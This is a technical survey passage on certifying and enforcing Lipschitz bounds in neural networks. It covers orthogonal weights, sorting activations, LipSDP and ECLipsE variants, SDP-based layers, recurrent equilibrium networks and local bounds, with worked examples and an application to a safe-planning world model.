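A limit on the spectral norm restricts only the direction that a layer stretches most. The layer may shrink all the others, and after several layers the network may be much less sensitive than the cap allows. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) therefore sets every singular value to 1. A square matrix with this property is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects its input without changing any length. The paper uses Björck orthonormalisation, an older algorithm whose simplest version repeatedly replaces each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2. A singular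 value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Starting from any value between 0 and √3, the result never exceeds 1, so stopping early may leave singular values below 1 but doesn't break the cap. Anil and colleagues ran two or three rounds per training step and at least 15 at the end.

### Why ReLU wastes the allowance

Orthogonal weights aren't enough to keep the gradient at length 1 if the activation discards part of the signal. A ReLU neuron that is off outputs zero, so a ReLU network with layer norms of at most 1 can have slope 1 only where all the neurons that matter are on. If they are always on, the network is linear. More generally, Anil and colleagues prove that a network with these layer norms is linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere and its activation acts on one component at a time, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1.

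The absolute value function shows how the product of layer norms can overstate a network's Lipschitz constant. A ReLU network can represent it as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with layer weights (1, −1) and (1, 1). Each layer has norm √2, so the product is 2, although the true constant is 1. To keep the product within a cap of 1, the engineer would have to halve the output.

Sorting activations avoid this. MaxMin splits a layer's values into pairs and outputs each pair with the larger value first. It only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of small changes to them. With first-layer weights (1, −1)/√2, it outputs |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, which second-layer weights (1, −1)/√2 combine into exactly |x|. Both layers have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is the Lipschitz constant of |x|.

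Anil and colleagues trained networks on a task whose best 1-Lipschitz solution, a cone, scores 1. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks scored 0.51, MaxMin networks 0.87, and networks with an activation that sorts the whole layer 1.00. With 512 inputs, ReLU fell to 0.46 and MaxMin to 0.72. The shortfall was smaller on real data. An MNIST network with its Lipschitz constant capped at 10 had a largest observed slope of about 8 with ReLU and closer to 10 with sorting.

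Anil and colleagues also prove that sorting networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, if each layer is limited in a norm based on the largest component. They leave the question open for spectral norms. ReLU's weakness also depends on the architecture. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that ReLU is enough in certain residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input instead of replacing it.

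### A world model with capped layers

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) applies these methods to a world model for a simulated robot. The model encodes each observation as a latent state z of 32 numbers and predicts the next one as f(z, u) = z + p(z, u). The correction p is a network with three linear layers and a form of MaxMin, and projection keeps its product bound at c − 1. The term z adds 1, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at most c. Younger trained models with c = 1.2, c = 1.5 and no cap. The cap of 1.2 is strict because a one-unit change in the action can move the predicted latent state by at most 0.2.

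A Lipschitz bound is not enough for the planner, which replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current plan, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new plan. This works well only if the model's slope changes gradually, and a Lipschitz bound limits the slope without limiting how fast it changes. For example, the absolute value has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. MaxMin has the same kind of kink where a = b, because the larger of a and b is (a + b + |a − b|)/2.

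Younger therefore replaces |t| with √(t² + δ²), where δ is 0.05. The smoothed activation still never increases the difference between two inputs. The slope of the replacement can change at a rate of up to 1/δ, or 20, so a smaller δ approximates MaxMin more closely but allows the slope to change faster. Younger proves that for a step of length s, the error of the linear approximation is at most βs²/2, where β depends on both δ and the layer limits. For three layers whose limits multiply to 1.5, β is at most 104. The error is then at most 0.0052 for a step of 0.01. For a step of 0.1, the formula gives 0.52, which is worse than the Lipschitz bound's 0.3, since the model and its linear approximation can each change by at most 0.15. Younger notes that β is a worst case, approached only where the two values in a pair are nearly equal.

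The tests used two tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. A robot must drive to a series of goals while avoiding hazards, and the episode ends at the first violation. A separate network, with the same cap, estimates the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planner limits how fast that estimate may fall. Younger started the planner from a small sampled plan and compared it with two planners that only sample, MPPI and CEM, which drew 128 times as many action sequences in about the same time.

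With c = 1.5, Younger's planner violated the constraint in 21% of episodes and each sampling planner in 25%. Neither difference was significant, and with the other models the sampling planners had the lower estimated violation rates. The table gives the differences in violation rate in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Negative numbers mean that Younger's planner had the lower rate.

| Cap c | Compared with MPPI | Compared with CEM |
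|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +1.7 (−4.0 to +7.3) | +3.8 (−1.7 to +9.2) |
| 1.5 | −3.8 (−9.0 to +1.5) | −3.3 (−8.4 to +1.7) |
| None | +1.7 (−3.8 to +7.1) | +1.7 (−3.6 to +7.0) |

With c = 1.5, the planner earned significantly more reward than CEM but not MPPI, and significantly more than both when it planned 20 or 30 steps ahead. Without the sampled start, it violated the constraint in 58% of episodes.

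The cap's clearest benefit was computational. In 18 of 20 comparisons, the planner stopped at its 40-iteration limit less often with a capped model than with the uncapped one. The cap also didn't reduce the reward. But Younger trained only one model per task and cap, so the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

None of this certifies the robot's safety. Younger writes that the planner enforces safety in the learned model rather than in the environment. He or she calls a plan "certified" when the planner has converged and the model predicts that the plan respects the safety constraint. This checks a single predicted trajectory and doesn't prove anything about a region of states. The distance estimate was still a useful warning. With a safety margin of at least 0.1 metres, a violation soon followed about 0.04% of the steps whose plan passed the check and 3% of those whose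 plan failed it, but 12 violations in 720 episodes came without a warning.

### What a tight cap costs

A cap below the real system's Lipschitz constant forces some error that more data or a larger network can't reduce. Suppose the real next states from x and y differ by K‖x − y‖, and the cap c is less than K. The model's predictions can differ by at most c‖x − y‖, so its errors at the two states add up to at least (K − c)‖x − y‖, and one of them is at least half of that. If F(x) = 2x on the interval from −1 to 1 and the cap is 1, the best model is f(x) = x, which is wrong by 1 at both ends.

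Classifiers can often meet a cap on the Lipschitz constant without losing accuracy, because the predicted class depends only on which output is largest, and dividing all the outputs by ten doesn't change that. This may be why a cap has so little effect on accuracy on MNIST. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) reports 96.5% accuracy with a bound of 140.6 for ordinary training, and 97.1% with a bound of 9.8 for its constrained method. But on a small two-dimensional task, lowering the bound from 339 to 35 reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 91.2%.

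Results are worse on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a method that trains against the product of norms reached only 35.5% accuracy, with a bound of 195,633. Another method from the same paper reached 63% with a bound of 65,464. That bound is also a product of layer bounds, but it holds only with high probability because the method checks each layer in randomly chosen directions. Using a product therefore does not by itself explain the first method's low accuracy. Neither bound is small enough to be of much use in a grid of cells.

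Capping the Lipschitz constant can also improve accuracy when the data are noisy. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) fitted networks to functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Unconstrained ReLU networks were slightly more accurate than GroupSort networks on noise-free data. When the data were noisy, the ReLU networks fitted the noise too, their Lipschitz constants rose to nearly 2.7, and the GroupSort networks were more accurate.

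Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that an intermediate limit on a world model's weights gave the highest reward in two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. They trained a controller inside each model and tested it on the actual task. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) cautions that such a result may not transfer to other planners. In its tests, training that made a model's latent dynamics contract was neither necessary nor sufficient for better planning.

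An improvement attributed to a cap may also come mostly from the rest of the architecture. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) tested this by retraining its world model without a spectral constraint on one of its matrices. The measured growth over twenty predicted steps rose only from 4.28-fold to 4.42-fold, compared with 8.74-fold for an earlier model, so the constraint accounted for very little of the difference between the earlier model and the new one.

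## Bounds from semidefinite programming

The product bound uses only the fact that ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The function −x also has this property, so the bound must also hold for neurons that reverse every change in their input. ReLU neurons can't do this, because ReLU never decreases. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues use this second property in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* to prove smaller bounds. Their method, LipSDP, solves a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues.

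### One hidden layer

Let f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ be a network, where φ applies ReLU to each hidden neuron. For any two inputs x and y that differ by d, the inputs of the hidden neurons differ by v = W₁d, because the biases cancel. If the neurons' outputs differ by w, the network's output differs by W₂w.

ReLU's slope between any two points is between 0 and 1. For each neuron i, therefore, wᵢ = sᵢvᵢ for some number sᵢ between 0 and 1, and

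wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0,

because the left side equals sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)vᵢ². This quadratic inequality expresses the slope restriction, and it also holds for the tanh and sigmoid activations. It rules out wᵢ = −vᵢ, which the product bound allows. It doesn't apply to sorting activations such as MaxMin, where each output depends on two inputs. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) derives other inequalities for those.

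The next step is to combine the neurons' inequalities. Multiply each one by 2λᵢ, where the multiplier λᵢ is zero or positive, and add them up. The sum is still at least zero. Now suppose that some number ρ satisfies

ρ‖d‖² − ‖W₂w‖² ≥ 2 Σ λᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ)

for all vectors d and w, including those the network can't produce. For the ones it can produce, the right side is at least zero, so the left side is too. Hence ‖W₂w‖ ≤ √ρ ‖d‖, and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound.

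Neither ReLU nor the biases appear in this condition any longer. Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic expression in d and w, which is never negative exactly when the matrix

```
[  ρI        −W₁ᵀΛ       ]
[ −ΛW₁      2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂   ]
```

has no negative eigenvalues. Here Λ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. The entries of the matrix are linear in ρ and the multipliers, so a solver can find the smallest possible ρ without getting stuck in a local minimum. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that a solution always exists. Large enough multipliers make the lower right block positive, and a large enough ρ then takes care of the rest.

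The test network g, with first-layer weights of 1 and second-layer weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1, is small enough to do by hand. Setting every multiplier to 2 and ρ to 4 gives

4d² − (w₁ − w₂ + w₃ − w₄)² − 4 Σ wᵢ(d − wᵢ) = (2d − w₁ − w₂ − w₃ − w₄)² + (w₁ + w₂ − w₃ − w₄)² + (w₁ − w₂ − w₃ + w₄)².

The right side is a sum of squares, so the condition holds and the bound is √4 = 2. This improves on the product bound of 4 but is still twice the true constant of 1. Other multipliers can't lower it further. The biases cancelled in the first step, so the method uses only the weights, and no such method can certify less than 2 for g.

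### Several hidden layers

In a deeper network, the differences between one hidden layer's outputs, multiplied by the next weight matrix, are the differences between the next layer's inputs. Each layer adds its own inequalities and its own diagonal matrix of multipliers. For three linear layers, the condition is that

```
[  ρI       −W₁ᵀΛ₁        0           ]
[ −Λ₁W₁      2Λ₁        −W₂ᵀΛ₂        ]
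[  0        −Λ₂W₂      2Λ₂ − W₃ᵀW₃    ]
```

has no negative eigenvalues. More layers extend the same pattern. The matrix is block-tridiagonal, which means that its only non-zero blocks are on the diagonal and immediately beside it, because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours.

The matrix has one row for every input and every hidden neuron, so the computation quickly becomes slow as the network grows. Fazlyab and colleagues offer LipSDP-Neuron, which gives each neuron its own multiplier, and LipSDP-Layer, which uses one multiplier per layer. For a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer about 8.

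Rescaling one neuron of g by 100, as before, raises the product bound to about 173. LipSDP-Neuron still gives 2, because dividing that neuron's multiplier by 10,000 undoes the change. LipSDP-Layer gives 87, because it can't adjust that neuron's multiplier separately.

For very deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues cut the network into pieces, bound each piece and multiply the results. With pieces of five layers, LipSDP-Neuron bounded a network of 500 layers and 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes, and LipSDP-Layer did so in about 4. The resulting bound can be loose because it doesn't account for cancellation between pieces, just as the product bound doesn't account for cancellation between layers.

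Fazlyab and colleagues report that their bounds almost coincide with the true Lipschitz constants of networks trained on MNIST. They base this on a comparison with the norm of the product of the weight matrices, ‖W₃W₂W₁‖ for three layers, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. This norm can exceed the true constant. In the earlier example of a dead neuron, it is a million although the output is always zero. The comparison therefore shows only that the bounds are close to the slope the network would have with every neuron on, which may never happen.

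### The withdrawn version

The paper originally included a third version, LipSDP-Network, which was supposed to be the most accurate. It added inequalities that coupled pairs of neurons, on the grounds that all neurons use the same activation function. For neurons i and j, it assumed that

(wᵢ − wⱼ)((vᵢ − vⱼ) − (wᵢ − wⱼ)) ≥ 0.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this is false. In their example, the input of one ReLU neuron rises by 1.5, from −1.5 to 0, and its output doesn't change. The input of another rises from 0 to 1, and its output also rises by 1. The left side is then −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. The coupled inequality can fail because it compares two changes that may happen on different parts of the activation's curve, while the slope restriction only compares two points on the curve.

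Pauli and colleagues constructed a tanh network with two hidden neurons that approximates a cosine, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. The coupled condition wrongly certified any positive constant, however small, as a Lipschitz bound for this network. The two neurons have the same incoming weight, so vᵢ = vⱼ, and the false inequality then forces wᵢ = wⱼ. The outgoing weights are −1 and 1, so the two changes cancel, as if the network were constant. The neurons of g also share an incoming weight, so coupling the first with the second and the third with the fourth would give g a Lipschitz bound of zero.

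The amended paper keeps only the diagonal multipliers, as do ul Abdeen and colleagues in their training method, but it also describes a setting in which coupling neurons is valid. At any single input, the slope restriction holds between two neurons because their input-output pairs lie on the same activation curve. If y is fixed, these inequalities can help bound how far f(x) is from f(y) for every x, and the resulting condition also includes the biases. This would suit a grid of cells, where the verifier only compares states with the centre of their cell. But it requires a separate semidefinite program for each centre, and the number of multipliers grows as the square of the number of neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues left testing it to future work.

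### Solving one layer at a time

The block-tridiagonal form makes it possible to avoid the large matrix altogether. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, eliminate the layers one after another, starting from the input. If all the multipliers are first divided by ρ, the calculation starts with M₁ = I, the identity matrix, and continues with

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Λₖ − ΛₖWₖMₖ⁻¹WₖᵀΛₖ.

The multipliers are valid if each of these matrices is positive definite, meaning all its eigenvalues are positive. If W is the last weight matrix and M the last matrix in the sequence, the smallest possible ρ is the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ. No matrix in the calculation is larger than a single layer.

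If two inputs are at most 1 apart, the difference z between the values that enter layer k satisfies zᵀMₖz ≤ 1, so z lies in an ellipsoid. The product bound uses only a ball at each layer. An ellipsoid can be long in some directions and short in others, so it retains some information about which changes the earlier layers can produce. If the next weight matrix mainly stretches a direction in which the ellipsoid is short, the bound grows less than it would with a ball.

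This decomposition does not loosen the bound, but the multipliers still have to be chosen. ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers by solving a small semidefinite program that minimizes the length of the ellipsoid's longest axis after the next weight matrix has acted on it. The best choice for the next layer isn't always best for the final output, so the bound can be slightly larger than LipSDP's. With one hidden layer, the next layer is the output, so the two methods agree. For g, both give a bound of 2.

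A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no semidefinite program. It gives all the neurons in a layer the same multiplier, 1/σₖ, where σₖ is the largest eigenvalue of WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ. For g, σ₁ is 4 and the multiplier is 1/4. M₂ then multiplies the outgoing weight vector, (1, −1, 1, −1), by 1/2. This vector has squared length 4, so ρ = 4/(1/2) = 8 and the bound is √8 ≈ 2.83.

### A family of closed forms

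*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) shows that the multiplier 1/σₖ can be replaced by c/σₖ for any c between 0 and 2. For g the bound becomes √(8/c), which is 2.83 for c = 1 and 2.48 for c = 1.3, and approaches LipSDP's bound of 2 as c approaches 2. The calculation fails at c = 2 itself, where M₂ has a zero eigenvalue.

Syed and Hu also show that the product bound comes from one valid choice of multipliers in the same program. The multiplier for layer k is 1 divided by the product of the squared norms of the first k weight matrices, and ρ is the square of the product of all the norms. For g, the multiplier is 1/4, the same as in ECLipsE-Fast, but ρ is 16 where 8 would be enough. LipSDP minimises ρ over all valid choices, so its bound is never larger than the product bound.

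The freedom to choose c has a practical benefit that the paper doesn't discuss. Power iteration underestimates σₖ, which would make a product bound invalid. In the multiplier, an underestimate only raises c, and the multiplier is valid as long as the estimate is more than half the true value, which keeps c below 2. The last eigenvalue gives the bound itself, so it must still be estimated from above.

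Syed and Hu's other formulas give each neuron its own multiplier. ECLipsE-GC divides c by the sum of the absolute values in the neuron's row of WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ. It relies on Gershgorin's circle theorem, which implies that a symmetric matrix has only positive eigenvalues if each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. ECLipsE-GCS rescales the neurons before taking the sums. ECLipsE-Shift handles the diagonal entries separately and uses an eigenvalue to bound the rest. For g, ECLipsE-GC and ECLipsE-GCS give √(8/c) again. ECLipsE-Shift gives √(1 + 3c), where c must be greater than 1, so its bound also approaches 2 as c approaches 1.

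The table compares the methods on four small networks. The first is the absolute value, written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The second is g, and the third is g with one neuron rescaled by 100. The fourth is the earlier pair of doubling and halving layers, with a ReLU added between them.

| Network | Product | ECLipsE-Fast | ECLipsE-GC, c = 1 | LipSDP-Layer | LipSDP-Neuron | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
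| Absolute value | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| g, one neuron rescaled | 173 | 122 | 12.5 | 87 | 2 | 1 |
| Doubling and halving | 4 | 2.87 | 1 | 2.13 | 1 | 1 |

LipSDP-Neuron gives the exact constant for the absolute value and for the two layers that undo each other, and it removes all the looseness caused by bad scaling. ECLipsE-GC achieves much of this without solving an optimisation problem, and it gives tighter bounds than LipSDP-Layer on the last two networks because it can treat neurons individually. None of the methods gives a bound below 2 for g. They also treat dead neurons, which are always off because of their biases, like any other neurons.

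### Sizes, times and bounds

Xu and Sivaranjani tested their methods on a laptop, using random ReLU networks with 2 to 100 layers and 20 to 100 neurons per layer. Syed and Hu later generated networks with the same code. Their values for ECLipsE-Fast match Xu and Sivaranjani's to every printed digit, so the networks appear to be the same and the two sets of results can be compared. These are the bounds for networks with 100 neurons per layer.

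| Method | 20 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.346 | 46.5 | 95.3 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.310 | 39.5 | 74.6 |
| ECLipsE-GC | 0.30 | 37.4 | 67.6 |
| ECLipsE | 0.276 | 33.3 | 57.7 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 0.276 | no result | no result |

For the 20-layer network, LipSDP-Neuron took 789 seconds and ECLipsE took 36, and their bounds agreed to three decimals. ECLipsE-Fast took 0.07 seconds. At 100 layers, ECLipsE took about three minutes and ECLipsE-Fast took 0.19 seconds. ECLipsE-GC was even faster because it replaces the eigenvalue with sums, and its bound was about 40% of the way from ECLipsE-Fast's to ECLipsE's.

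These times reflect how the methods scale. For n hidden layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani give the computational complexity as O(n⁴m⁴) for LipSDP, O(nm⁴) for ECLipsE and O(nm³) for ECLipsE-Fast. ECLipsE therefore scales linearly with depth, but still with the fourth power of width. On 50-layer networks, it exceeded the 30-minute limit at a width of 300, while ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds at a width of 1,000.

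The improvement over the product bound was larger for deep, narrow networks. With 50 layers, ECLipsE's bound was 62% lower than the product bound for 20 neurons per layer and 28% lower for 100 neurons per layer. With two layers, it was about 16% lower. Most world models that predict physical variables have only a few layers, so results on random networks with 50 or 100 layers may overstate how useful these methods would be in practice.

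Even a modest reduction in the bound, from 95.3 to 57.7, divides the number of grid cells by about 20 if the state has six variables. The verifier computes the bound only once but has to check every cell, so running ECLipsE for a few minutes can save far more time later.

No closed form was best on every network. On three-layer MNIST networks with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-Fast gave bounds between 18.8 and 19.9. Syed and Hu lowered them by 3% to 8% with ECLipsE-Shift, and c = 1.3 was better than c = 1. On the deep random networks, c = 1.3 made the bounds worse, and ECLipsE-GCS gave 91.3 at 100 layers, hardly better than the product. Every formula gives a valid bound, so Syed and Hu recommend computing them all for several values of c and keeping the smallest result.

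### Other ways to reduce the cost

In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) split the large block-tridiagonal matrix into a sum of smaller ones, each covering two neighbouring layers, and require each to satisfy the condition separately. A theorem on chordal graphs, which describe how the non-zero entries are arranged, guarantees that this is possible whenever the large matrix satisfies the condition. Unlike ECLipsE, the method still optimises all the multipliers together, so its bound is identical to LipSDP's. In tests on 50 random networks, it was much faster than LipSDP at depths above 20. Xue and colleagues found it wasn't necessarily faster at depths of 10 or less, probably because setting up many small constraints also takes time.

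The paper also introduced a parameter τ that couples nearby neurons, and reported that raising it improved the bounds by at least a factor of ten. These couplings are invalid for the same reason as those in LipSDP-Network, because they are the same couplings. After publication, Xue and colleagues added a footnote saying that in general only τ = 0, which has no coupling, certifies the Lipschitz constant. The improved bounds are therefore not certificates, though the splitting remains correct.

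Two other methods did poorly in Xu and Sivaranjani's comparison. The running time of CPLip, an older method, grows exponentially with depth. With 40 neurons per layer, it rose from 0.4 seconds at 10 layers to 615 seconds at 20. LipDiff reformulates the semidefinite program to run on graphics processors, but its bounds on the deep networks were between 1.7 and 2.6 million times the product bound.

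Another limitation of LipSDP is that it measures distance by Euclidean length, but a grid of cubes is easier to use with the largest difference in any one variable. Converting a Euclidean bound to that distance multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs, about 3.7 for the fourteen state variables of a robot arm and 28 for an MNIST image. *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) avoids the conversion with a method called LiPopt, which treats the slope of each neuron as an unknown number between 0 and 1. The rate of change of the output is then a polynomial in these slopes and the direction of the input change, and any upper bound on the polynomial is a Lipschitz bound.

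To prove such a bound, LiPopt writes the gap between the bound and the polynomial as a sum of terms that can't be negative. The polynomial for g, when its input rises, is s₁ − s₂ + s₃ − s₄, and

2 − (s₁ − s₂ + s₃ − s₄) = (1 − s₁) + s₂ + (1 − s₃) + s₄.

Every term on the right is at least zero, so the slope is at most 2. A similar sum covers a falling input. In larger networks the terms are products of several slopes, and a linear program finds their coefficients. Allowing longer products tightens the bound but makes the program much larger. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and an MNIST image as input, products of two factors require about 1.5 million coefficients and products of three about 930 million. LiPopt therefore works best when most of the network's weights are zero. The theory also assumes a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU.

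Latorre and colleagues tested LiPopt on an MNIST network with two hidden layers, after removing 95% of its weights. For one of the outputs, the largest slope at 50,000 random points was 84.2. LiPopt proved an upper bound of 94.6, or 88.3 with longer products. A different semidefinite program gave 98.8, and the product bound was 691.5. The true constant must therefore be between 84.2 and 88.3, a gap of less than 5%. However, the paper defines its networks without biases, so this result provides little evidence about networks like g, for which the looseness of the bound comes entirely from the biases.

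### Networks that satisfy the condition by design

The LipSDP condition can be used to constrain a network during training as well as to certify a finished one. Pauli and colleagues alternate between fitting the data and moving a copy of the weights into the set that satisfies the condition for a chosen bound. The copy meets the bound at every stage. But they keep the multipliers fixed, which makes the constraint stricter than necessary, and every round requires solving a semidefinite program.

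More recent architectures build the condition into the formula for a layer, so that ordinary training can't violate it. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL, which Araujo, Havens and colleagues proposed in 2023, computes

h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹φ(Wᵀx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix large enough that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. If two inputs differ by d, let v = Wᵀd and let w be the difference between the activations' outputs. Expanding the square and using the condition on T gives

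‖h(x) − h(y)‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − 4 Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ)/Tᵢᵢ.

The slope restriction makes the sum nonnegative, so the layer never increases the distance between two inputs. T can be computed from row sums, as in ECLipsE-GCS. For a single variable with W = T = 1 and no bias, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|, so one ReLU neuron is enough to represent the absolute value, up to sign, with a certified Lipschitz bound of exactly 1.

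Wang and Manchester's sandwich layer, also from 2023, has no term that copies the input. It computes

h(x) = √2 AᵀΨφ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries and AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. The entries of Ψ play the part of the multipliers, and training adjusts them together with the weights. The proof again combines the neurons' inequalities. Writing z for BᵀΨw, it gives

‖h(x) − h(y)‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − ‖d − √2 z‖² ≤ ‖d‖².

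Wang and Manchester proved that a feed-forward network satisfies the LipSDP bound if and only if it can be written with these layers. Designers who use them therefore exclude no network that LipSDP would certify, but they have to choose the bound in advance. Both kinds of layer outperformed earlier Lipschitz networks in tests of robust image classification. Like LipSDP, they ignore biases when bounding the Lipschitz constant, so g with its present weights would be allowed only under a bound of 2 or more, although its true constant is 1.

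### Dynamics models with a guaranteed bound

Some dynamics models carry a hidden state from one step to the next, so their predictions can depend on earlier inputs. Revay, Wang and Manchester extended the same inequalities to these models in 2021 by introducing recurrent equilibrium networks. At each step, the next hidden state, the output and the inputs of the neurons are all linear functions of the current hidden state, the external input and the neurons' outputs. The neurons can feed into one another within a step, so the model may have to solve an equation for mutually consistent values, which are the "equilibrium" in the name.

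By construction, the parameters guarantee contraction and a Lipschitz bound on whole sequences. Contraction means that two runs with the same inputs but different starting states converge. The Lipschitz bound means that if two runs start from the same hidden state, the Euclidean distance between their output sequences is at most γ times the distance between their input sequences, where the designer can choose γ.

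Solving the equation at every step is slow. R2DN, which Barbara, Wang and Manchester proposed in 2025, removes it by connecting a linear system to an ordinary deep network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. A one-variable example shows how the guarantee arises. Suppose that

x' = 0.5x + 0.3φ(x) + u,

where φ is any such network. From one step to the next, the difference between two runs with the same inputs shrinks to at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 of its size. A change of one unit in a single input therefore changes the later states by at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5 in total, and γ = 5 is a valid bound for the whole sequence. The network φ can be as deep as the designer likes without affecting this argument. Barbara and colleagues compared R2DN with recurrent equilibrium networks on identifying a system from data, estimating its hidden state and controlling it. Training and prediction were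 up to ten times faster, with similar test performance.

A verifier that covers a region with a grid of states needs to compare different starting states under the same action, whereas the bound γ compares input sequences from the same starting state. Contraction does compare starting states, but it usually measures the distance between hidden states in a norm learned during training, and converting that distance to physical units can add a large factor. Requiring contraction also rules out accurate models of some real systems. For example, two pendulums balanced almost upright move apart as they fall, so a model whose trajectories always converge can't predict both of them accurately.

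## Local and exact constants, and how loose the bounds are

The product bound and LipSDP use only a network's weights, so they can't certify less than 2 for g, even though g's Lipschitz constant is 1. A smaller bound must also use the biases, because they determine which neurons can be on at the same time. One way is to restrict the inputs to a region and work out which neurons can be on there.

### From ranges to slopes

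When x lies between −2 and 5, the inputs to g's four neurons lie in the ranges [−1, 6], [−2, 5], [−11, −4] and [−12, −5]. The third and fourth neurons are always off, so their slopes are 0. The first two may be on or off, so their slopes s₁ and s₂ can be anything from 0 to 1. The slope of g is s₁ − s₂, which lies between −1 and 1. The local bound is therefore 1, which is exact because g has slope 1 between −1 and 0.

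In a deeper network, the verifier computes the ranges layer by layer. Simple interval arithmetic makes them too wide because it treats every occurrence of a variable as independent. If two neurons both output x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) reduces this error by storing each neuron's input as a linear formula in the network's inputs, so that x − x cancels. No single linear formula describes a neuron that may be on or off, so *LipBaB* gives that neuron's output a new variable with its own range.

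These ranges give a bound on the Jacobian, which is W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ for a network with three linear layers. Each diagonal entry of D₁ and D₂ is 1 for a neuron that is always on, 0 for one that is always off, and the interval [0, 1] for one that is undecided. Multiplying the matrices with interval arithmetic gives a range for every partial derivative. Let U contain the largest absolute value in each range. No Jacobian in the region has a larger norm than U, because removing minus signs and then increasing entries never lowers a matrix's norm. This holds for every p-norm, including the ∞-norm, which measures the largest difference in any one variable and so suits a grid of cubes.

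The bound can be loose when many neurons are undecided, because it ignores relations between the entries. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) computed it over the whole input space for a small network trained to predict wine quality. The result was 25.3, compared with 6.10 for the product bound and 4.23 for the true constant.

Linear bound propagation is a more accurate way to find the ranges. It encloses each neuron's output between two linear functions and propagates these bounds through the network. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why it works well on boxes but badly on Euclidean balls. The standard method first encloses the ball in a box, and in n dimensions the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. A grid of cubic cells avoids this loss of accuracy because each cell is already a box.

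### ECLipsE-Gen-Local

ECLipsE, from the previous section, carries a matrix from layer to layer that describes an ellipsoid of possible changes. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends it to also carry the range of each neuron's input over a ball of radius r around a chosen network input. At layer k, the diagonal entries of WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ are the squares of Lipschitz bounds for the individual neurons' inputs. The algorithm runs the network at the centre of the ball, and each neuron's input can differ from its value there by at most r times its bound.

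This range limits the neuron's slope to an interval from α to β. A tanh neuron whose input stays between 1 and 2, for example, has a slope between 0.07 and 0.42. The slope restriction becomes

(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0,

where v and w are again the changes in the neuron's input and output. The algorithm uses this inequality to choose the layer's multipliers, computes the next matrix and moves on. If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the layer is linear, and the algorithm multiplies its weight matrix into the next one. Cancellation between the two layers then lowers the bound, as it would not if the algorithm multiplied their norms.

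Of the three variants, Acc solves a small semidefinite program to give each neuron its own multiplier, Fast solves one for a single multiplier per layer, and CF uses a formula. Their bounds for g on [−2, 5] are about 1.005, 1.41 and 2, respectively. All three detect that the last two neurons are off, but those neurons still enter the final calculation through their outgoing weights. Acc nearly removes their effect by giving them very large multipliers. Deleting the two neurons first would lower the three bounds to 1, 1 and 1.41.

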